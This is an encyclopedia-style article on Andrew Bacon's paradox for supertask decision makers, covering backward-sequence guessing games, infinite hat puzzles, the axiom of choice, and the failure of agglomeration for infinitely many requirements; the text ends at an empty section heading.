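# Andrew Bacon's paradox for supertask decision makers

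## The two puzzles

The paradox for supertask decision makers is a pair of puzzles about rational choice by the philosopher Andrew Bacon, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2011. In each puzzle, someone faces infinitely many rounds within an hour, each with an easy choice between two options. Bacon claims that a person can choose rightly at any given round but cannot choose rightly at all of them. Both options stay open at every remaining round, whatever has happened so far.

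The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Supertasks* (2016) recounts an earlier puzzle by Jeffrey Barrett and Frank Arntzenius, in which a player can take the better offer every time but ends up with nothing by doing so. In Bacon's puzzles, no possible course of events contains all the right choices, so the problem arises before totals are considered.

### Supertasks and backward sequences

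A supertask is an infinite sequence of tasks that someone completes in a finite time. J. F. Thomson coined the word in 1954, but the idea goes back to Zeno's runner, who covers half of a track, then half of what remains, and so on. This sequence has a first step but no last one. We can also divide the same run into a sequence that has a last step but no first one, since the runner must cover a quarter of the track just before the last half, an eighth just before that quarter, and so on.

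Both of Bacon's puzzles use a backward sequence, which is an infinite sequence with a last member and no first. Norton, in *Reversed Supertasks*, points out that such sequences are odd because the runner must already have completed infinitely many tasks to get started.

Bacon's rounds take place at 1/n hours past noon, one for each positive whole number n. Round 1 is at one o'clock, round 2 at half past twelve, round 3 at twenty past, and round 60 at one minute past, so higher-numbered rounds happen earlier. There is no round at noon, and at any time after noon, infinitely many rounds have already happened. After round 3, only two remain. The players remember everything that has happened.

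A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move for every possible history of play so far. A strategy is winning if a player who follows it at every round wins. Both definitions come from ordinary game theory, where the history before the first move is empty, but here the history is infinite at every round.

### Puzzle one: Alice and Bob

In each round Alice calls 1 or 0, and then Bob, who has heard her, calls 1 or 0. Alice wins if Bob matches her at least once; otherwise Bob wins.

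Bob's part looks trivial. His strategy is to call the opposite of whatever Alice has just called. If he does this at every round, their calls never match, so he wins.

Alice prepares her strategy before noon by considering all the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that Bob might produce, with one digit for each round. She sorts them into classes, putting two sequences in the same class if they differ at only finitely many rounds. For instance, the sequence of all 0s shares a class with the sequence that has 1s at rounds 1 to 1,000,000 and 0s everywhere else. The sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 belongs to a different class because it differs from the all-0 sequence at infinitely many rounds. Every sequence falls into exactly one class. Alice picks one representative sequence from each class and memorises it.

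This picking relies on the Axiom of Choice, the principle that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. *A probabilistic look at the infinite hat-guessing game* (2025) uses the axiom in the same way in a related problem. There are as many classes as there are real numbers, and each class has as many members as there are whole numbers, as Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan (2025) observe in *Games with infinite past*, their study of games with no beginning. The axiom guarantees that a suitable function exists but gives no way to construct it, so Alice is a very idealised player.

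When round n arrives, Alice has heard Bob's calls at rounds n + 1, n + 2 and so on, but not his calls at rounds n down to 1. She already knows which class his whole sequence will belong to, because the n missing digits are finite in number and so can't change the class. She then calls the digit at place n in that class's representative.

The proof that she wins, if she does this throughout, goes as follows.

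1. Let b be the complete sequence of Bob's calls over the hour, and let r be the representative of its class.
2. At every round Alice's information is enough to identify this class, and it is the same class each time. So she consults the same r at every round.
3. Since b and r belong to one class, they differ in only finitely many places.
4. Alice's call at each round is r's digit for that round. Bob matches her wherever b agrees with r, which is at every round with at most finitely many exceptions.

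One match would have been enough, and she gets infinitely many.

So Alice and Bob each have a winning strategy in a game that only one of them can win. If both followed their strategies at every round, Bob would match Alice infinitely often and also never match her. Hence they do not both follow their strategies at every round. Yet nothing prevents either of them from doing so at any particular round, since Alice only has to recall a digit and Bob only has to give a different one.

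The failure also extends to all but finitely many rounds. At any round where both players follow their strategies, Alice calls r's digit and Bob calls the opposite, so b differs from r at that round. Since b differs from r only finitely often, both players follow their strategies at only finitely many rounds in any possible play of the game. If Bob contradicts Alice at every round, Alice must have made the wrong call at all but finitely many of them, although she knew the right one each time and was free to make it.

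At any given round, if Bob has already matched Alice, she has won. Otherwise, he can guarantee a win by contradicting her in each of the finitely many rounds that remain. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove more generally that in a game of this type, where one player's win is the other's loss, exactly one player can force a win from any given position. Alice's strategy guarantees a match only if she has followed it through an infinite past, so it does not let her force one starting from any particular round.

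### Puzzle two: Alice and the chocolates

Unlike the first puzzle, the second does not involve Bob or the Axiom of Choice. At each round Alice chooses 1 or 0, and she earns a chocolate for that round if she follows this rule: choose 1 if you chose 0 at every earlier round, otherwise choose 0. She likes chocolate, and earning one now never prevents her from earning one later, because she can follow the rule at every remaining round whatever she chose before. So at each round, she clearly should follow the rule.

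Suppose that she follows the rule at every round. Either she chooses 1 at some round or she never does.

In the first case, she chooses 1 at some round n. Since she followed the rule there, she had chosen 0 at every earlier round, that is, at rounds n + 1, n + 2, n + 3 and so on. So at round n + 1 she chose 0 after choosing 0 at every round before it. The rule required her to choose 1 at that round, so she broke it, contrary to the supposition.

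That leaves the case where she never chooses 1. Then, at each round, she had chosen 0 at every earlier round, so she broke the rule by not choosing 1. Both cases contradict the supposition, so she cannot follow the rule at every round.

Whatever she chooses, she misses infinitely many chocolates. If she chooses 1 only finitely many times, she chooses 0 at infinitely many rounds with no earlier 1, and each of those 0s breaks the rule. If she chooses 1 infinitely often, each of those 1s has another 1 before it, so each breaks the rule. She may still earn infinitely many chocolates, for example by alternating between 1 and 0, which earns her one at every 0. She can also earn every chocolate on any finite list of rounds by choosing 1 at some round before all of them and 0 from then on.

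Bacon later retold the puzzle in *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox* with more familiar motives, which make the rule seem less artificial. A man whose past has no first day decides each day whether to press a button. Pressing it brings a chocolate if he has never pressed it before, and a zap if he has. He wants chocolate and dislikes zaps, and these preferences lead him to Alice's rule. If he never presses, he passes up a chocolate every day. If he presses on some day and never presses when it would bring a zap, that day is the first on which he presses, so he passed up a chocolate the day before.

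This puzzle is modelled on Yablo's paradox, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo's *Paradox without Self-Reference*. The paradox concerns an infinite list of sentences, S1, S2, S3 and so on, each meaning that every later sentence in the list is untrue. Suppose that some sentence Sn is true. Then all the sentences after it are untrue, including S(n+1). But all the sentences after S(n+1) are also untrue, which makes S(n+1) true. This is a contradiction, so no sentence in the list is true. But then all the sentences after S1 are untrue, which makes S1 true, another contradiction. Replacing "Sn is true" with "Alice chooses 1 at round n" gives Alice's puzzle. Sentences later in the list correspond to rounds earlier in the hour, and both halves of the argument carry over line by line.

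Yablo offered the list as a relative of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") in which no sentence refers to itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Yablo Paradox* dates its first appearance to 1985 and the well-known short version to 1993, and describes a long dispute over whether it contains some hidden circularity. Graham Priest argued in 1997 that it does, because all the sentences come from one predicate that is defined in terms of itself. Alice's puzzle doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled, because her rule doesn't mention truth and what she should do at each round depends only on her choices in earlier rounds.

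In a finite version of the chocolate game, there are N rounds, starting with round N and ending with round 1. There are no rounds before round N, so Alice has trivially chosen 0 at all of them, and she plays 1. At every later round she has already played 1, so she plays 0. She collects N chocolates, however large N is.

Letting N grow shows what goes wrong in the infinite version. The solution always has a single 1, at the first round, 1/N hours past noon. As N increases, the 1 moves closer to noon, and the entry at any fixed round eventually becomes 0. The limit is the sequence of all 0s, which breaks the rule at every round.

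### Play without a first round

The same difference applies to games in general. Suppose two players each have a strategy and their game has a first round. Before that round the history is empty, so each strategy gives a definite opening move. Those moves form the history from which the strategies give the moves for round two, and so on, possibly without end. Two strategies in a forward game therefore determine exactly one course of play. Opponents cannot both have winning strategies, because if each followed his own, the resulting course of play would have only one winner.

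A backward game has no empty history from which to start this construction. There may therefore be no course of play that fits the strategies, as in both of Bacon's puzzles, or there may be several. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues give the example of one player whose strategy is "repeat your previous move". Choosing 0 at every round fits this strategy, and so does choosing 1 at every round. In a forward game, this instruction would not be a strategy unless it also specified an opening move.

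In their analysis, if two courses of play both fit a given set of strategies and agree up to some round, they also agree at every later round, because the same history leads to the same next move. Given a past, the strategies therefore determine the rest of the game, just as they do in a forward game. But the strategies may fit more than one infinite past, or none.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues note that if each player's move depends only on the last k moves, for some fixed number k, at least one course of play always fits the players' strategies. Alice's strategies in both puzzles depend on her entire past. In the guessing game, Alice can follow her strategy throughout if Bob's calls are, say, all 0s, and Bob can contradict her throughout if she always calls 1, but no course of play fits both strategies together. In the chocolate puzzle, no course of play fits Alice's rule even though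 she is playing alone.

Rules of the chocolate type can also arise from ordinary incentives. In another of Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' examples, a single player earns more the more often he plays 1, but gets nothing if he plays 1 at every round. Each round counts for a fixed fraction of the round after it. He therefore needs one 0, and he loses least by playing it as early as possible. Backward induction, the standard method of finding the best last move and then working back one round at a time, yields this strategy: play 0 if you have played 1 at every earlier round, otherwise play 1. This is Alice's rule with the digits swapped, and nobody can follow it at every round. Wherever the player puts his one 0, he would have done better to put it earlier.

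The problem also arises in games without an infinite past. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) points out that a game outside the usual finite or step-by-step setting may have no outcome that fits all the players' strategies, or more than one. Bollobás, Leader and Walters (2009), in *Lion and Man*, study a pursuit game in which a lion and a man with the same top speed move continuously and can react instantly to each other. The game has a starting time, but there is no first moment after it. On an ordinary disc, only the man has a winning strategy. He runs in straight lines for set stretches of time, so one can work out the play against any lion stretch by stretch, as in a forward game. In certain other spaces, the lion has a winning strategy that guarantees a catch by a fixed time, and the man also has one that guarantees he is never caught.

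The lion and the man can both have winning strategies because it may be impossible for both to follow them in the same game. Bollobás and colleagues point out that such a game would require a path for the lion and a path for the man, each the prescribed response to the other, and there is no general reason why two such paths should exist. The same applies to Alice and Bob. A proof that a strategy is winning shows that anyone who follows it at every round will win, but not that anyone can follow it at every round.

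## Guessing coins and hats

Alice can follow her strategy at every round of the guessing game as long as Bob's calls do not depend on hers. Suppose that, instead of contradicting her, Bob tosses a fair coin after each of her calls and reports 1 for heads or 0 for tails. If Alice uses her representatives as before, the proof from the first puzzle still holds, and she guesses all but finitely many tosses correctly.

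This holds for every possible sequence of tosses, so it doesn't depend on luck. It is surprising because the tosses don't influence each other, so we would expect the earlier ones to be useless for predicting the next.

### The hat version

Mathematicians usually present the result with hats. Infinitely many prisoners, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, stand in a line, each facing the prisoners with higher numbers. A guard tosses a coin for each prisoner to decide whether he gets a red or a blue hat. Each prisoner sees all the hats in front of him, but not his own or those behind him. They all guess the colour of their own hats aloud at the same time, and the guards shoot everyone who guesses wrong. The prisoners may agree on a strategy beforehand, and they want one that guarantees that only finitely many of them die.

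Prisoner n is in the same position as Alice at round n, because only n hats are hidden from him. If all the prisoners have memorised the same representatives, each can guess as Alice does, and only finitely many of them are wrong. Each prisoner guesses once, and they all guess at the same time, so the result does not depend on anyone completing a supertask.

The philosopher Agustín Rayo teaches this puzzle at MIT as "Bacon's Problem". In his lecture notes, *Omega-sequence Paradoxes (Part II)* (MIT OpenCourseWare), he credits it to Bacon and gives it a paradox grade of 7 out of 10, one point below Yablo's paradox.

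The idea is much older. Hardin and Taylor, in *An Introduction to Infinite Hat Problems* (2008), trace it to a result that Fred Galvin obtained in 1964 and published in 1965 as a problem in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Nathaniel Eldredge, in *A probabilistic look at the infinite hat-guessing game*, dates the problem to 1966, when the journal printed the first solution. Galvin asked for a function f such that, for every sequence of real numbers x1, x2, x3, ..., xn = f(x(n+1), x(n+2), ...) for all but finitely many n. The same f is used at every place in the sequence and does not take n as an input. With such a function, Alice could guess all but finitely many tosses correctly without knowing the time.

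Yuval Gabay and Michael O'Connor, then graduate students at Cornell, devised the hat version later, in spring 2004. Their theorem covers any set of players and any set of colours, as long as each player sees all but finitely many of the other hats. Hardin and Taylor describe the two arguments as similar, but different enough that neither includes the other.

Nothing like this is possible in a finite line. Hardin and Taylor prove that a finite group guessing between two colours can guarantee at least one correct guess only if there is a loop of players who each see the next, and a line has no such loop. Whatever strategy the prisoners choose, we can make them all wrong by choosing their hat colours from front to back. The front prisoner sees no hats, so his strategy fixes his guess, and we give him the other colour. That fixes the guess of the prisoner behind him, so we can do the same to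 him, and so on to the back. This method doesn't work on Bacon's line, which has no front prisoner.

### Finitely many, but no fixed limit

The first solution the *Monthly* printed was wrong. In terms of hats, its strategy was supposed to guarantee that at most one player guesses wrong, but Eldredge shows that no strategy can guarantee this or any other fixed limit on the number of wrong guesses.

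For any number n, there are 2^n assignments in which every prisoner after the nth has a red hat, because only the first n hats can vary. For each of the first n prisoners, these assignments can be sorted into pairs that differ only in his hat. Whatever the strategy, he makes the same guess in both members of a pair because he sees the same hats, so he is right in one and wrong in the other. He is therefore wrong in exactly half of the 2^n assignments.

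The same is true of each of the first n prisoners, so on average n/2 of them are wrong. At least one assignment must reach this average. Setting n = 2,000,002 therefore rules out a guarantee of at most a million wrong guesses, because some assignment produces at least 1,000,001.

Making only a finite number of mistakes means that Alice guessed every toss correctly from noon until some later moment, but this doesn't help her guess the later tosses. When round 10 arrives, ten tosses remain, with 1,024 equally likely outcomes. By the same pairing argument, she will get five of the ten guesses right on average.

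### One guesser's chance of being right

A fair coin determines each prisoner's hat, and he sees nothing that bears on how it landed. So his chance of guessing correctly seems to be 1/2, even though it is certain that all but finitely many prisoners will be right. Rayo suspects that this chance is ill-defined and gives his reasons in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Problem Sets 7 and 8* (2019).

If 1 stands for blue, a prisoner with a blue hat is right if the representative of the actual class has a 1 at his place. Rayo asks how likely it is that the class received such a representative. Each class has as many members as there are whole numbers, so we can list its members. We can then calculate what share of the first m members have a 1 at the prisoner's place, and what value this share approaches as m grows.

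One natural way to list the class of the all-0 sequence is to count in binary, writing each numeral with its units digit first and following it with 0s. Every second sequence in this list has a 1 in the first place, so prisoner 1 gets a chance of 1/2. But we could rearrange the list so that only every third sequence has a 1 there, and his chance would be 1/3. For any whole number k ≥ 2, some list gives him a chance of 1/k.

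We would therefore need a natural list for each class, and Rayo argues that no explicit rule can provide one. Such a rule would let us choose the first sequence in each list as the representative, but no explicit rule can choose a representative for every class.

*Probability in the Infinite Hat Game* (Bachor 2018), a student essay on Rayo's course, defends the answer 1/2. Bachor first argues that Rayo considers too many sequences. Prisoner n sees every hat after his own, so only 2^n sequences in the class are compatible with what he sees. These are equally likely, because n fair coins determine which one occurs. The prisoner makes the same guess in all of them, and it is right in exactly half.

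The second argument concerns the chance, before the guard hands out the hats, that the prisoner will guess correctly. Bacon considers a uniform way of assigning probabilities to all sets of hat assignments, meaning that no probability changes if we swap the meaning of heads and tails for some of the coins. Swapping them for one prisoner's coin turns every assignment in which he is right into one in which he is wrong, and vice versa. The two sets are therefore equally probable, and since together they cover every case, each has probability 1/2.

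In Bachor's view, each prisoner has a 1/2 chance of being right and all but finitely many are right, and these claims only seem to conflict. Unlike guesses made by tossing coins, the prisoners' guesses are not independent. *Problem Set 3* (2019), from Rayo's course on MIT OpenCourseWare, has a simple example of how this can help a group. Two prisoners see each other's hats, and both go free if at least one of them guesses his own colour correctly. One can name the colour he sees, and the other can name the opposite of the colour he sees. Each then has a 1/2 chance of being right, but exactly one of them is always right.

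This kind of correlation can't fully explain the infinite line. When the prisoners use representatives, changing finitely many hats does not affect anyone's guess, so changing one prisoner's hat changes only whether he is right. In any group of k prisoners, all 2^k patterns of right and wrong guesses are therefore equally likely on Bachor's assumptions, as if they had guessed by tossing coins. Any two prisoners in the line are both right with probability 1/4, whereas the two prisoners who see each other's hats are never both right.

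It follows that, for any given N, the probability that every prisoner from N onwards is right is smaller than 1/2^k for every k, so it must be 0. Yet this is certain to happen for some N. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires probabilities to be countably additive, meaning that the probability that at least one of a sequence of mutually exclusive events happens must equal the sum of their probabilities, even if the sequence is infinite. Bachor requires this only for finitely many events. Giving every prisoner a chance of 1/2 satisfies the weaker requirement but not the ordinary one, which lends some support to Rayo's suspicion.

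### What ordinary probability allows

Eldredge asks how well the players can do if their strategy is measurable, so that ordinary probability theory applies to it. A strategy is measurable if, for each player, the set of hat assignments that lead him to guess a given colour has a well-defined probability. Every player in Eldredge's game sees all the other hats, and so has more information than Bacon's prisoners do.

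As n grows, the fraction of correct guesses among the first n players may approach a single value or keep fluctuating. The lower density of the correct guessers is the lowest value that this fraction keeps returning to or approaching, and the upper density is the highest. Eldredge's Theorem 4.1 states that under any measurable strategy, with probability 1, the lower density is at most 1/2 and the upper density is at least 1/2. Infinitely many players are then right and infinitely many are wrong.

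The proof has three main steps.

1. Even if we know every hat except player i's, the chance that player i is right is still exactly 1/2.
2. Suppose we know only the first m hats. Every player after the mth still has a chance of 1/2, so the expected fraction of correct guesses among the first k players is at most 1/2 + m/k. As k grows, m/k shrinks to 0, so our best estimate of the lower density is at most 1/2.
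3. If the strategy is measurable, these estimates approach the true lower density, with probability 1, as we learn more hats. Since none of them exceeds 1/2, neither does the lower density.

Swapping right and wrong in the argument gives the result for the upper density. The third step of the argument fails for representatives, because knowing the first m hats doesn't narrow down which class the sequence belongs to, however large m is.

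Measurable strategies can still make the fraction of correct guesses fluctuate widely. Eldredge divides the players into blocks, each far larger than all the previous ones together. The players in each block guess on the assumption that their block has an even number of white hats. If it does, they all guess correctly, and otherwise they all guess wrong. With probability 1, there are infinitely many blocks of each kind, so the fraction of correct guesses keeps returning close to 1 and close to 0.

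Alice can't even do this with coins, because she knows only the earlier tosses. If her strategy is measurable, she has a 1/2 chance of guessing correctly in each round, regardless of the earlier tosses and whether she guessed them correctly. Her correct and incorrect guesses therefore behave like tosses of a fair coin, so by the law of large numbers, the fraction of correct guesses in the last n rounds approaches 1/2 with probability 1 as n grows.

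Theorem 4.1 also shows that the original strategy needs the Axiom of Choice. Eldredge's proof uses only the other standard axioms of set theory and dependent choice, a weaker principle that allows choices to be made one after another. Robert Solovay showed that these axioms are consistent with the assumption that every set of real numbers is measurable, provided that a certain stronger theory is consistent. Under that assumption every strategy is measurable, so no strategy can guarantee that all but finitely many players are right. We therefore cannot prove from the weaker axioms alone that such a strategy exists.

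Hardin and Taylor had already reached this conclusion with a different proof, which assumes only that the standard axioms without choice are consistent. Eldredge's theorem extends it to strategies with weaker guarantees, such as success for all but finitely many of the players with composite numbers.

Eldredge imagines a consultant who works out a strategy and sends it to the players over a link that can carry only countably many bits (at most one for each whole number). A standard encoding covers a large family of measurable strategies. To send a strategy that beats the limits of Theorem 4.1, the consultant would have to devise a special code and then find a way to communicate that code.

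### A strategy without the Axiom of Choice

In an essay, Richard McMasters objects that nobody could specify the representatives or share them with anyone else. This is a serious difficulty for the prisoners, who all need the same ones. Alice plays alone, but she too must use the same representatives at every round. She can avoid the difficulty, though, because she needs only one match to win.

*Coin guessing without the Axiom of Choice* (Pruss 2015) describes a much simpler strategy. Someone with an infinite past guesses a coin toss every day until 2100, knowing all the earlier results. They guess heads if infinitely many of the past tosses were heads, and tails otherwise. This guarantees infinitely many correct guesses.

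At any point only finitely many tosses remain, and they can't affect whether the whole sequence contains infinitely many heads. The guesser therefore gets the same answer to that question every day and makes the same guess. If there are infinitely many heads, he always guesses heads and is right on the infinitely many days the coin lands heads. If there are only finitely many, he always guesses tails and is right on all but finitely many days. Hardin and Taylor gave the same rule for hats seven years earlier.

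Someone who always guesses heads will also be right infinitely often with probability 1. But every toss could land tails, and then he would never be right. Pruss's strategy succeeds in that case too. One reader of Pruss's post objected that the strategy gives no advantage to someone who adopts it today, since only finitely many guesses remain. Pruss replied that the question is which policy it would be best to have always followed.

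Alice can instead call 1 if Bob has already called 1 infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. If she does this at every round, she matches him infinitely often and wins. Bob still wins if he contradicts her at every round, so both players have winning strategies again. Anyone can state Alice's new rule in a sentence and share it, and the proof that it wins does not use the Axiom of Choice. McMasters's objection therefore applies to her original strategy but not to the puzzle.

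The original strategy, which uses representatives, gives a stronger result than the simpler rule. With it, both players can follow their strategies at only finitely many rounds, whereas with the simpler rule both may do so at infinitely many. For example, suppose that Alice always calls 1 while Bob alternates between 1 and 0. She follows her rule throughout and he follows his whenever he calls 0, so both follow their rules at infinitely many rounds. But at least one of them must also fail at infinitely many rounds, because Bob calls the digit that Alice's rule prescribes infinitely often, and each time either she did not call that digit or he did not contradict her.

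The simpler rule still requires Alice to use information about infinitely many earlier rounds. In a follow-up post, Pruss shows that she cannot do without it. If a strategy uses only finitely many past tosses at each round, then some sequence of tosses makes every guess wrong. To make just the last N guesses wrong, we can let all the earlier tosses be tails and then set each of the N tosses to the opposite of the guess. Pruss uses the compactness theorem, a standard result in logic, to get from these finite cases to a single sequence that makes every guess wrong. He first relied on the Axiom of Choice here, but later reported a proof without it.

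So in the game against Bob, if Alice consults only finitely many of his calls at each round, there is a course of play in which both players follow their strategies throughout and Bob wins. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' result about players who use only their last k moves requires k to be the same at every round. Here, the number of calls Alice consults may grow without limit as the rounds approach noon. Pruss takes the need for infinitely many past tosses as evidence for causal finitism, his thesis that nothing can have infinitely many causes in its history.

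Rayo's *Problem Set 3* includes a version of the game, which he credits to Yablo, that replaces each player with an infinite team so that each person chooses only once. Rayo asks his students whether the set-up settles who will fail to follow their team's strategy. The rules do not settle this. If the second team tossed coins, everyone in the first could follow its strategy, and if the first team tossed coins, everyone in the second could contradict them. Coin tosses do not depend on the guesses, so Alice can follow her strategy whatever sequence of tosses occurs. When Bob contradicts her, his call at each round depends on her guess, which depends on all his earlier calls, and no sequence of calls satisfies both strategies.

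## What rationality can require over infinitely many choices

Alice plays the chocolate puzzle alone, so other people's choices cannot explain why she never manages to follow her rule at every round. Bacon looks for the explanation in what it means to be rational, and considers both Alice's dispositions and the requirements she is under.

### Dispositions

A rational person is disposed to choose well even in situations that she may never face. Someone who never gambles may still be disposed to refuse bad bets. Alice can likewise be disposed, before noon, to follow the rule after every possible history of play. This means that for each round and each history, if she reached that round with that history, she would choose the digit that the rule prescribes. All these conditionals can be true together as long as she never plays.

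If Alice plays, she reaches every round with some actual history. If the statements about those histories were all true, she would follow the rule at every round. That is impossible, so at least one of the statements must be false. They would all be true for an ideally rational agent, so such an agent cannot be in Alice's situation, even if an ordinary person can.

Bacon introduces two duplicates, Alice and Ecila, who have the same dispositions. Suppose only one of them ever faces the infinite sequence of choices. She must choose wrongly at some point, while the other may never do so. They seem equally rational if we judge them by their initial dispositions, but not if we judge them by what they do.

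One difficulty is that nobody could see Alice act on her disposition at, say, round 3 without first taking her through infinitely many earlier rounds. She must break the rule at infinitely many rounds, and only three rounds remain when round 3 begins, so she has already broken it infinitely often. It is hard to see why we should still expect her to follow it at round 3.

### Requirements that do not add up

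Bacon's argument about requirements does not depend on what Alice is disposed to do. For each round, rationality requires her to follow the rule at that round. But she cannot follow it at all the rounds, and rationality does not require the impossible. So rationality does not require her to follow the rule at all the rounds.

If this is right, two principles fail. The first, the deontic Barcan formula, is that if each thing is required to be F, then it is required that everything be F. In symbols, this is ∀x O(Fx) → O(∀x Fx), where O means "it is required that". Here the things are rounds, and a round is F if Alice follows the rule at it. The second, agglomeration, is that if each of several things is required, then doing all of them is required. It lets us infer O(p1 and p2 and p3 and ...) from O(p1), O(p2), O(p3) and so on.

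Principles similar to agglomeration fail for other expressions, though agglomeration itself sounds obvious. *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’* gives the example of someone who can afford either of two cars but not both. Bacon's argument does not count against agglomeration for finitely many requirements, because Alice can follow the rule at every round on any finite list.

Bacon thinks the failure of agglomeration matters more than the failure of the Barcan formula, which is open to doubt for other reasons. Suppose a law requires everyone now alive to pay a tax but exempts anyone born later. Everyone who now exists must pay, but the law does not require that everyone pay, because it permits exempt people to be born. This kind of counterexample depends on who or what exists. Bacon's rounds are the same whatever Alice does, and agglomeration makes no general claim about everything that exists.

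Agglomeration is also built into the usual logic of requirements, in which something is required if it happens in every ideal course of events. If Alice followed the rule at round 1 in every ideal course of events, and likewise at round 2, round 3 and so on, then in each of them she would follow it at every round. But following it at every round is impossible, so this logic cannot describe the requirements Bacon has in mind.

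Some logicians define requirement without assuming that anything is ideal: something is required if it happens in some possible course of events and in every other that is at least as good. Suppose that you may name any whole number and will receive that many dollars. For every number k, you are required to name a number greater than k, because you do so in every outcome at least as good as receiving k + 1 dollars. Yet you cannot name a number greater than every k. Agglomeration therefore holds for any finite number of requirements but fails for infinitely many, even when there is only one choice to make. This makes Bacon's conclusion less strange than it first appears.

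### What Alice must do at a round

Bacon's argument also depends on what rationality requires of Alice at a given round. It could require her to follow the rule, whatever her past choices have been, or to perform the particular act that the rule prescribes given her actual past choices, such as choosing 1.

Suppose Alice chooses 0 at every round. Then at each round she has chosen 0 at every earlier one, so she is required to choose 1. She could have chosen 1 at every round. If she instead chooses 1 infinitely often, she is required to choose 0 at every round, and she could have done that too. Whatever she does, the required choices form a sequence of 0s and 1s, and she could have chosen any such sequence. Similarly, in the game against Bob, each player could have made all the calls that were required of him given how play actually went.

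If rationality requires only these particular acts, nothing impossible follows from agglomeration. Bacon's counterexample therefore works only if rationality requires Alice to follow the rule.

Someone who prefers to speak of particular acts still has to accept an odd result. If Alice actually chooses 0 throughout, agglomeration implies that she is required to choose 1 throughout, which would also earn her no chocolates. The same problem arises in a game with only two rounds. If she chooses 0 in both, she was required to choose 1 each time, but doing so would have earned her one chocolate, whereas 1 followed by 0 would have earned her two. She is required to choose 1 in the second round only because she failed to choose it in the first. The odd result therefore comes from combining a requirement with another that arises only if she violates the first, and doesn't depend on there being infinitely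 many choices.

Both ways of describing the requirement have some merit. Before noon, we can tell Alice to follow the rule at each round without knowing what she will do. But when a round arrives, her past is fixed and she can only choose between 1 and 0. Someone who thinks requirements concern only the options open at the time can accept Bacon's proof and still keep agglomeration.

### Sequences that end in a loss

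In most other puzzles about infinitely many choices, the agent can make the best choice every time but regrets the result. Barrett and Arntzenius, in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (1999), imagine an agent with no money and an infinite stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At the nth transaction, he can either take one bill from the top of the stack, or take 2^(n+1) bills and then return the lowest-numbered bill he holds, which is immediately destroyed. At the first transaction, he gains $1 from the first option and $3 from the second.

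If the decision maker always takes the larger offer, he returns bill 1 at the first transaction, bill 2 at the second, and so on. After a supertask of these transactions he has nothing, because he has returned every bill he received. If he had taken one bill each time, he would have kept them all.

*A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle* (García Fronti, 2008) describes two objections to this story. Mark Machina argued that the set-up does not determine what the agent has at the end. Myron Pulier argued that the infinite sum of the agent's gains is not well defined. In a simplified version, for example, the larger offer brings a net gain of $2 each time, so the agent's wealth grows without limit before the end, and the gains do not sum to $0.

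Arntzenius and Barrett (2002), in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling*, reply that these objections rest on a misunderstanding of the puzzle and of supertasks in general. As García Fronti explains, they track the individual bills instead of adding up the gains. Each bill follows a definite path from the bank to the agent and back, and the paths together determine who has which bills at the end. They also give a version in which each extra bill is worth less to the agent than the one before, so the value of his wealth is always finite.

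This reply must assume that a returned bill stays returned, since the steps within a supertask do not by logic alone determine the state after it. The assumption is natural for paper money, but it would not help if the bills had no separate identities, as García Fronti notes for a world in which quantum mechanics makes them impossible to track.

Neither objection affects Bacon's chocolate puzzle, because Alice spends each reward before the next round, leaving no final pile to count or sum to calculate.

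### Satan's Apple and binding

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, find a mistake in the agent's reasoning in a similar puzzle. A man repeatedly accepts ten roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. His mistake is to ignore the later offers when he considers the first. If he is going to accept infinitely many later offers, he will burn every rouble he receives, so he gains nothing by accepting the first offer.

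They then describe a puzzle in which the agent does not make this mistake. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

Satan asks Eve to consider piece 1. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, she can add this one and stay. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled whether or not she takes this one. Either way, she does better to take it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion a value of −10. Eve ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece.

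Suppose first that Eve decides about all the pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that she need not take piece 1 just because taking it is better whatever else she takes. She would have to if there were only finitely many combinations. One of them would then be at least as good as all the others, and it would include piece 1, since otherwise adding that piece would improve it. But with infinitely many pieces there is no best combination, because any infinite set gets her expelled and any finite set can be improved by adding another piece.

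In such cases, they say, the question of what she should choose has no single answer, and we can only rank the options. The same is true if God offers you a life of any finite length and you always want a longer one. Asking for two years is more rational than asking for one, but no request is the most rational.

Suppose Eve decides about the pieces one at a time, faster and faster. If she can bind herself, committing in advance to a whole plan that her later choices cannot depart from, she is in much the same position as before. She could commit to taking only the first million pieces. Without this ability, she can still form such a plan, but she will have a good reason to abandon it when she reaches the piece after the millionth.

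Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve cannot bind herself, and is sure that her present choice will not influence her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and considers only her interests. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The other advisors should reason the same way about their own pieces, and the combined result is that Eve is expelled.

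They therefore blame Eve's expulsion on her inability to bind herself, not on any irrationality. They hold that there are no standards of rationality for a whole sequence of choices beyond the standards for the individual choices, so Eve has done nothing irrational if each of her choices is rational.

They cannot excuse Alice in this way. Eve suffers because she makes the right choice about every piece. But if the rule gives the right choice at each round, Alice makes infinitely many wrong choices whatever she does.

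Meacham rejects the defence even for Eve. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision problem. Her success in that problem would not justify a theory that leads her to disaster in the original one. The defence would be more convincing if every theory led her to disaster without binding, but Meacham constructs one that does not. Under his "cohesive" decision theory, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do if she could. It permits Eve to stop after some finite number of pieces, even though nothing forces her to.

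### Alice's plans

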